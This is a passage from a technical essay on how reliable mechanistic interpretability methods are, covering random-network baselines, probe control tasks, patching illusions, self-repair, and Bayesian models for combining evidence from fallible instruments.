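The error rates are themselves estimates. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a proposed interpretation failed to match a network, and put a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, around the result. For 10 false alarms out of 50, this interval runs from about 10 to 34 per cent. Even if the sensitivity were exactly 0.9, a positive result could favour the hypothesis by anywhere from 2.7 to 1 to 9 to 1.

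### Random networks

Researchers seldom have 100 components with known roles, so they tend to estimate one error rate at a time. It is easier to create cases where a component is known to lack the claimed role. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method reports in it is a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery returning plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in its brain that appeared to respond, because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of statistical tests.

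The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis on the real network and again on $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's score and $T_b$ the score of copy $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The value $\hat p$ estimates how often a random network would score at least as well as the real one, which is the false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the observed score. If none of 20 random copies scores at least as well as the real network, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

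The test compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. For the locations of places in Pythia-160M, a small language model, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer) and randomised everything after them. Those embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The trained layers improved on that only slightly, though the difference from the random copies was clear by the last layers.

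Information can be present even when a probe fails the random-network test. Much about a word's part of speech can already be read from its embedding and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add. Passing the test addresses only one way a claim could be false. A truth probe could do better on the trained network than on every random copy and still be detecting something that only correlates with truth.

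The paper therefore recommends choosing a comparison that suits the question, for example by randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained copy. It also recommends that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining and which explanations they would allow, and that they report their uncertainty and how poorly the best explanation fits. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper treats the existence of such equally good explanations as the deepest problem, and comparison with a random network does not solve it.

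### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens the researchers had marked correctly in further examples. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, so the measure can detect some failures. But a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that an autoencoder has captured something the network learned.

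Trained models and their random copies did differ on another measure, the range of tokens each feature responded to. In the later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider range, while most features in random copies still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already present in language. If so, the features would describe the input correctly without revealing anything about training.

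Researchers can check an autoencoder's features directly on artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder room for exactly 3,200 features. They made some directions far more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Reconstruction quality was therefore no guide to how many features were right. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, and another design recovered 3 out of 3,200. Because recovery varies so much with the design and the data, a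 single error rate for sparse autoencoders would mean very little.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. One of these baselines is less random than it looks, because each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baselines with completely frozen parts are better evidence, and the researchers found those competitive as well.

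### Control tasks and headroom for probes

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a high score shows only that the probe can memorise words. If a probe were 95 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 90 per cent accurate on the control task, the 5-point gap would be better evidence about the network than the 95 per cent accuracy.

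The input may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this by placing each probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score obtainable from some simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this fraction of it:

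$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an effect from the results of several studies, a task for which he could compute both limits exactly. When he changed the data, the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the network's representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom before the change and 82 per cent after it.

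The measure also helps with hypothesis H, about how a model judges whether statements are true. For Marks and Tegmark's comparisons between numbers, letter and word sequences alone predict the labels with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe that does well on these statements tells us little. But a text classifier trained on the comparisons and tested on Spanish words scores 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes reach 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, they recover

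$$\frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

of the headroom. This is good evidence for the half of H that concerns representation, though not for the half that concerns use.

Other published probes did worse. Some researchers had reported that Llama-2-Chat represents a user's age, gender, education and economic status, with probe accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. Garg notes that the model may still have such representations, but these conversations can't settle the question because they were written to reveal the attributes. His reanalysis also covers Othello-GPT, a network trained on board-game moves. The choice of simple description affects every result, and for language models he had to set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate it.

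### Networks with known mechanisms

Random networks provide only false cases, so researchers who want to measure a method's sensitivity also need networks whose mechanisms they already know. InterpBench, the collection that Geng and colleagues used, starts from short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns each program into a transformer. InterpBench's developers then trained networks that keep the same circuit but have weights and activations closer to those of ordinary models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this collection. It includes 84 circuits and describes the role of each of their 163 components.

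Geng and colleagues used such networks to test faithfulness scores. They took a known circuit and swapped some of its connections for others, keeping the size the same. They then compared circuits in pairs. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more often gave the full model's answers on unseen prompts when activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. A misranking occurs when the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score. They did the same with published circuits in ordinary language models, including one for indirect object identification (IOI). In that task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

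The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits that the score misranked, depending on what replaced the signals outside the circuit.

| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, language model | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year, language model | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| InterpBench task 97 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| InterpBench task 93 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 70.1 |

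Dividing the share of correct rankings by the share of wrong ones gives a likelihood ratio. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, a higher faithfulness score favors a circuit by at most 22 to 1 when the replacements come from another prompt. When the replacements are zeros, the ratio is at most 0.87 to 1, which is slight evidence *against* the higher-scoring circuit. An error rate for a faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only if the researcher specifies the replacement.

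Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements, which cause components inside the circuit to receive inputs unlike those in a normal run. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings they selected for this experiment. The low error rates in the first column are probably slight underestimates, because the test of which circuit is better used the same kind of replacement. A circuit can also match the model's answers without having the right mechanism, although the known InterpBench circuits matched at least 97 per cent of those answers.

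### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation can miss a component's real contribution when later components compensate for its removal, as in the experiments that Hu and colleagues cite. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which might otherwise explain the effect by teaching a network to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything it does through later components. Suppose a head adds 0.5. The researcher replaces its output with one from unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. But when the researcher runs the rest of the network, it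 falls by only 0.2. The rest of the network has restored the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, across models of different sizes and families. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect, so the model did better without that head. Researchers therefore cannot correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage.

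Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, which reduces this number to $S'$ and amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of the simplest case they consider,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

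Suppose $S/S'$ is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 without any change in the output of later attention heads or MLPs.

Self-repair lowers sensitivity, so it weakens negative results most. If it reduced the invented method's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5, a positive would still count 2.5 to 1 for the claim, but a negative would count only 1.6 to 1 against it instead of 8 to 1. The small drop is accurate evidence about whether the model can work without the head, but it is misleading about what the head contributes in a normal run. To measure that contribution, researchers can hold later components at their original values during the ablation.

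### The subspace patching illusion

Patching can also suggest a cause that is not there. A whole activation carries many pieces of information, so researchers often patch only one direction in it. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the one from the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by optimisation, adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

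*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can succeed even when that direction combines two that the network does not use. The first, called disconnected, differs between the two prompts but does not affect the output. The second, called dormant, can affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the dormant one, which then changes the output.

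They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns the number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, which equals $x$. All the information travels through $h_3$. Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ in the original run and $(5, 0, 5)$ in the other.
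2. Their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Adding $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$, so the patched values are $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although $h_3$ is still 1. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that $v$ carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the two names, one in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100 per cent means the patch removed the preference, and a higher score means the patch reversed it.

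| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the disconnected part of a genuine direction should make no difference, but in the MLP it removed most of the effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect survived, and other experiments supported that direction. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a small edit to the weights can work through a dormant pathway. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

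Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that networks spread information over many units, and that there is no reason to expect the directions along which activations vary to avoid those that later weights ignore. In their view, the experiments had revealed a fact about the geometry of representations. They also applied the test to $h_3$, the one unit in the copying network that everyone agrees carries the input. Removing its disconnected part left the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector gave 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction also counts as an illusion.

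The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but that calculation used a shorter one. With the vector scaled to length 1, patching produces the hidden values $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. The test cannot distinguish the two in this network, where the output is a single number. The objection to the test therefore still holds here, but the figure of 1.8 does not support it. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

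Wu and colleagues regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They point out that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the model's average preference on this task was about 3.5 logits, so a reduction of 46.7 per cent is far from trivial. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

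They also concede that the labels are arbitrary in the copying network, because rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether a pathway that only the patch activates is part of the network's mechanism. The whole-activation result of −8 per cent is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to track the order of names.

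More recent work shows that the problem extends beyond dormant pathways. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In Makelov and colleagues' MLP, patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7 and patching the whole activation had an effect of −8, so the remainder must have contributed roughly −55. Whenever a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest has an opposing effect. The residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, by 17 points, even though Makelov and colleagues count it as a success.

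Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, DAS trained this way found a direction in the final activation that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Inside the networks, the usual version also found effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Treating a large effect from a learned direction as evidence that the network uses that place therefore produces many false positives, unless the researcher also reports the effect of patching the whole activation.

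### Whether error rates carry over to large models

The main objection to this calibration is that an error rate measured on some networks may not apply to others. A compiled circuit does one job in a known place, whereas a large language model may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and which one it uses may depend on the prompt. If redundancy increases with size, ablation will miss more of these pathways in a large model than benchmarks on small networks suggest.

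There is some evidence that error rates shift. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random networks fairly well at 70 million parameters, but much less well at 6.9 billion. Someone who had calibrated the score on the smaller model would trust it too much on the larger one. Error rates can also change when the networks stay the same. Geng and colleagues found misranking rates of 4.4 to 7.8 per cent for altered circuits in ordinary language models, with replacements from other prompts. On the same four tasks, the rates were 13.2 to 24.4 per cent for circuits produced by automated search methods, which are the circuits researchers have to choose between in practice.

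A method can still work outside the setting where researchers calibrated it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a score for whether two networks use the same algorithm. The score separated six hand-written algorithms for one task well, in a test with 100 networks per algorithm. They then applied it to language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters on the IOI task. Average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't provide an error rate, because the earlier studies are not ground truth and there were unexplained exceptions.

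Large models do allow a partial check. Researchers can randomise a copy of the very model they are studying, or patch the whole activation at the same place, and so estimate a false-positive rate without relying on a smaller network. Because sensitivity cannot exceed 1, this limits how much a positive result can count:

$$\mathrm{LR}_+ \le \frac{1}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

If a method gives a positive result in a fifth of the cases where a claim is false, a positive result is at most 5-to-1 evidence for the claim, however sensitive the method is. Setting a similar limit for negative results requires an estimate of the method's sensitivity. To estimate that, researchers need cases where the claim is known to be true, which they have mostly in small networks.

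## Updating belief when methods agree or disagree

A likelihood ratio determines how far one result should move belief in a claim. Researchers with a probe result and a patching result have two ratios and need a rule for combining them. They are also unlikely to know either method's error rates exactly, so a disagreement should change how much they trust the methods as well as what they believe about the network.

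### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write $\neg H$ for "H is false", and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two results. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction treats the two results as a package. To split it, start with the case where H is true. The probability of both results is then the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first:

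$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H) = P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid E_1,H)$$

If the results are conditionally independent, someone who already knows that H is true learns nothing about $E_2$ from $E_1$, so the last factor is just $P(E_2\mid H)$. The same step works for $\neg H$, and the fraction becomes a product:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid\neg H)}$$

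H is the claim that a model represents whether a statement is true and uses that representation to answer. Suppose, using invented rates, that a probe gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, and that patching finds no effect with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false. The 0.6 is high because information is often decodable in networks that do not use it. A positive probe result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a null patching result has a ratio of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. If the initial belief in H is 0.5, the odds are 1. Both results together change the odds to 1.5 × 0.22 ≈ 1/3, which lowers belief in H to 0.25.

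The same rates cover all four combinations of results.

| Probe | Patching | Combined ratio | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Effect | 12 | 0.92 |
| Negative | Effect | 2 | 0.67 |
| Positive | No effect | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Negative | No effect | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Counting votes would treat both middle rows as ties and leave belief at 0.5, but belief should rise to two-thirds in one row and halve in the other. Three positive probes would outvote one null patching result, yet the combined ratio is 1.5³ × 0.22 = 0.75, which lowers belief to 0.43. A fourth positive probe would be needed to raise it above 0.5. This calculation probably overstates the probes' evidence, because probes fitted to the same activations are unlikely to be conditionally independent.

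### When the reliability of an instrument is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the error rates. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled the case where nobody is sure whether an instrument works at all. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$, and a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive result with probability $a$ whatever the truth. The instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, simplified the model by having the instrument test the hypothesis directly. The calculations below do the same unless they mention consequences.

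A positive result now has the ratio

$$\frac{r + a(1-r)}{a(1-r)}$$

If $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a negative result has a ratio of 1/3. If instrument A gives a positive result and a separate instrument B gives a negative one, the ratios cancel and belief in H stays at 0.5.

Trust in the instruments does change. Before the tests there are four equally likely possibilities about which instruments are reliable, and each makes the results more or less probable:

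| Reliable instruments | Chance of A positive, B negative | Chance of both positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two reliable instruments cannot disagree, so a disagreement rules out the top row and leaves three equally likely possibilities. Each instrument is reliable in only one of them, so trust in each drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If both results are positive, the chances in the right-hand column add up to 1.25. The first two rows, where instrument A is reliable, add up to 0.75, so trust in A rises to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Trust in B rises by the same amount, by symmetry. Belief in H rises to 0.9, since the combined ratio is 9.

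A third instrument with the same $r$ and $a$ can break the tie. If it agrees with A, belief in H rises to 0.75, trust in A returns to 1/2 and trust in B falls to 1/6. Someone who had recorded only "inconclusive" after the first two tests would have missed that trust in B had already fallen.

Which method a researcher trusts less after a disagreement depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. If they start with a belief in H of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and A and B disagree as before, their belief in H again does not change, but their trust in A rises to 0.6 and their trust in B falls to 0.07. A sceptic who started at 0.1 would draw the opposite conclusion about the two methods from the same data.

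Trusting a source less because it contradicts what you already believe is not necessarily irrational. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of a woman who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. It seems reasonable for her to trust him less because she already believes otherwise, and also to move her belief a little towards his claim if she used to think him reliable. But she has no separate check on him, so she is judging his reliability by the same belief that his claim should be testing. Merdes and colleagues compared a model that updates belief and trust together in this way with a more flexible one, in which a source can also be a systematic liar, and concluded that neither solves this bootstrapping problem. This is a reason to measure the error rates of interpretability tools on networks where the answer is known,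 before the tools disagree about a network where it isn't.

### Repeating a test or changing the instrument

Most scientists would rather confirm a finding with a second instrument than repeat it on the first. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Those other things include the likelihood ratio each result would have on its own.

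Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis is false in their model. Let $r$ be 0.2 and $a$ be 0.1, so that the instruments are probably bad and a bad instrument rarely gives a positive result. One positive result has a ratio of 0.28/0.08 = 3.5. Two positive results from separate instruments have a ratio of 3.5² = 12.25. For two positive results from the *same* instrument it is

$$\frac{r+a^2(1-r)}{a^2(1-r)} = \frac{0.208}{0.008} = 26$$

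If H is false, one instrument is slightly more likely than two to give two misleading positives (0.008 against 0.0064), which is the danger that motivates the variety-of-evidence thesis. But if H is true, one instrument gives two positives with probability 0.208, and two instruments do so with probability only 0.0784. This is because a single instrument gives both positives whenever it is reliable, whereas two instruments do so only if each is either reliable or positive by chance.

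The same effect appears in the researcher's trust in the instruments. With a prior belief of 0.5 in H, two positives from a single instrument raise trust in it from 0.2 to 0.93, because a randomiser would produce two positives in a row only 1% of the time. If two separate instruments each give one positive, trust in each rises from 0.2 to 0.66.

One instrument beats two whenever

$$2(1-a)(1-r) > 1$$

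which requires both $r$ and $a$ to be below 0.5. When they equal 0.5, two positives have a ratio of 5 from one instrument and 9 from two, so the usual advice holds. The exception isn't confined to instruments that test a hypothesis directly, either. Bovens and Hartmann give an example with an imperfect consequence of the hypothesis in which belief reaches 0.80 with one instrument and 0.77 with two.

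### Instruments with a systematic bias

The result depends on a strange feature of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which treats an unreliable procedure as a randomiser. Such a procedure would sooner or later give contradictory results, so each repeat that agrees with the earlier ones is reassuring. Claveau asks us to imagine computing a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then running the same command again. The second run will return the same number even if the correlation is worthless as evidence about cause, perhaps because a third factor drives both quantities.

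Claveau therefore made unreliability systematic. An unreliable instrument is stuck on positive with probability $a$ and stuck on negative otherwise. With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, a single positive result still has a ratio of 3.5, but a second positive from the same instrument adds nothing, since the instrument would repeat its first result whether or not it was reliable. Two positives from separate instruments still have a ratio of 12.25. The two models agree when each instrument gives only one result, because a single result cannot distinguish a randomising instrument from a stuck one. With this change, two fully independent instruments always give stronger support than one.

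In both models, a reliable instrument never errs and an unreliable one is pure noise. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, dropped both assumptions. Their reliable instruments make random errors, and their unreliable ones are biased towards positive results but don't always give them. For example, a reliable instrument might give a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, and a biased one with probabilities 0.95 and 0.6. If the instrument is equally likely to be either, a single positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The table compares this example with the other two models.

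| An unreliable instrument | One positive | Two from one instrument | Two from separate instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises | 3.5 | 26 | 12.25 |
| Is stuck on one answer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Leans towards positive | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.25 |

In the bottom row, repeating a test with the same instrument adds some support, but less than switching instruments. The variety-of-evidence thesis can fail here too, but only if a positive result from the biased instrument has a higher likelihood ratio than one from the reliable instrument. In the example, the biased instrument's false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.12. At 0.11, a single instrument does better than two, but the difference is negligible (69.8 to 69.4). Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

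*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, a summary of this work, explains that the failures have opposite causes. Repeated positives suggest that the hypothesis is true and the instrument reliable in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but that the hypothesis is true and the instrument biased in Osimani and Landes's. In Osimani and Landes's model, ten positives in a row from one instrument with the rates above lower trust in it from 0.5 to 0.15, because a reliable instrument would probably have missed at least once. Belief in H still rises, to 0.99, since even the biased instrument gives fewer positives when H is false. In the randomiser model with $r$ and $a$ at 0.5, the same run would raise trust to more than 0.99.

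### Partial independence and different predictions

Real instruments are usually only partly independent of each other. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. The ICARUS experiment could check this with its own detector, but it used the same neutrino beam from CERN. Claveau extended his model to cover such cases and found that more independence sometimes weakened the support for a hypothesis, but only when an instrument's chance of being reliable was below 0.18.

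Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these exceptions to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which gives negative probabilities for some settings. Landes proposed a linear scale instead, on which two instruments share their condition with some probability and are otherwise independent. This scale removes the exceptions in Claveau's model, but those in the other two models remain. Not all of Claveau's exceptions involve negative probabilities, so Landes's case rests partly on his scale being more natural, which it seems to be. It is also easy to use. If two instruments with $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$ have an even chance of sharing their condition, two positives have a ratio of 4.1, much closer to the 3.5 of a repeated test than to the 12.25 of two independent instruments.

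Testing different predictions with one instrument raises a more serious problem for the thesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep the systematic bias but again treat a hypothesis's consequences as imperfect indicators of its truth. Suppose a hypothesis makes several predictions, each of which comes true 33 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. The instrument is reliable with probability 0.75 and, if unreliable, is stuck on positive with probability 0.33. One positive result raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive for the same prediction leaves belief at 0.79, but a second positive for a different prediction lowers it to 0.67.

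Two unlikely predictions have apparently both come true, and an instrument stuck on positive results explains this better than the hypothesis does. The probability of a positive bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first result and to 0.67 after the second. Unlike Claveau's earlier exceptions, this one arises with an instrument most people would have trusted. Claveau and Grenier call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb", although more varied predictions helped in most of the settings they examined. A researcher whose one pipeline keeps confirming surprising predictions of H would do well to run it on a case where the prediction should fail.

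### Which model fits an interpretability tool

For an exact rerun, systematic bias seems to be the best default assumption. Repeating a patching experiment on the same prompts is very like Claveau's repeated correlation, because the transformer computes the same activations each time. If distributed alignment search has found a direction that works through a dormant pathway, patching along that direction will succeed again on a rerun. Even errors that look random across cases can repeat within each case. Faithfulness scores that rely on zeros can misrank a pair of circuits about as often as a coin toss would, but scoring the same pair again in the same way would give the same ranking.

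Results do vary when researchers draw new prompts, or retrain a probe or a mask from a different random start. Osimani and Landes's model fits these cases better, and it also allows a sound tool to make mistakes. It needs one amendment, because its biased instruments lean towards positive results. A direction optimised to produce a large effect has that bias, but ablation in a network that repairs itself leans towards negative results, so a run of null results from it should arouse suspicion.

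None of the three models covers an error of known size. Claveau points out that a clock that is late by a known amount still gives the right travel time once someone corrects for it. Similarly, if an attribution method always returned half the true effect, a researcher could double its scores rather than discard them as noise.

The randomiser is still useful, as Merdes and colleagues argue, as a minimal model for someone who knows almost nothing about how a source produces its reports, and many researchers trying a new tool are in that position. The trust calculations, in which A and B disagree, also give the same answer whether an unreliable tool randomises or is stuck, because they use only one result from each tool. The ratio of 26 does not carry over to interpretability, because ten identical reruns of a probe are worth about as much as one.

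### Missing probabilities and missing hypotheses

The probabilities used in Bayes' theorem have to come from elsewhere. The figure of 0.2 for a null patching result when H is true was a guess, but the calculation can show how much the conclusion depends on it. If self-repair raised the figure to 0.5, a positive probe and a null patching result would leave belief in H at 0.45 instead of 0.25. Belief would fall below its starting point of 0.5 for any figure under 0.6. Researchers who disagree about H could then investigate whether patching misses more than 60 per cent of real cases.

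Some philosophers build such ranges into the theory with imprecise probabilities, which replace each single number with a set of numbers. Landes and Destercke (2025) found in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* that the variety-of-evidence thesis then has two versions. It could mean that varied evidence raises belief in a hypothesis more than less varied evidence does, or that it reduces uncertainty more, and neither version holds in general.

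Hypotheses that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Mayo (2000), in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence*, objects that Bayesian and other logics of evidence need an exhaustive list of hypotheses, which scientists seldom have, and that they have no place for error probabilities. The second objection has less force here, where error rates are the main input. But the first applies fully, because the probability of a result if H is false is an average over all the ways H could be false, weighted by how likely each is.

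Suppose the researcher had considered two equally likely rivals to H. Under the first, the model does not represent truth, and the probe succeeds with probability 0.3. Under the second, the model represents truth but does not use it, and the probe succeeds with probability 0.9. The average is the 0.6 used earlier. Patching finds nothing with probability 0.9 under both rivals.

Now a colleague suggests a third explanation, that the model may track how familiar a statement sounds, which usually goes with truth in this dataset, and use that to answer. H would then be false, but both experiments would come out just as they do when H is true. If we give this rival half of the probability that belonged to $\neg H$, we have to work out the chance of both results under each rival before averaging, because the results are no longer independent under $\neg H$ as a whole. For the conflicting results,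 belief in H rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the probe and patching had both been positive, the combined ratio would drop from 12 to 1.8, and belief from 0.92 to 0.65. Overlooking this rival causes a larger error when the methods agree, because it predicts their agreement as well as H does.

A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else", but nobody can say how likely each result would be under such an unspecified hypothesis. A more modest approach is to compare H only with specific rivals. Suppose the rival is that the model represents truth but does not use it. The positive probe result is equally likely under both hypotheses (0.9/0.9 = 1), so it favours neither, while the null patching result favours the rival by 4.5 to 1. This comparison does not require a list of every possible hypothesis, but it shows only how two hypotheses compare, and both may be wrong.

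## When agreement between methods counts for little

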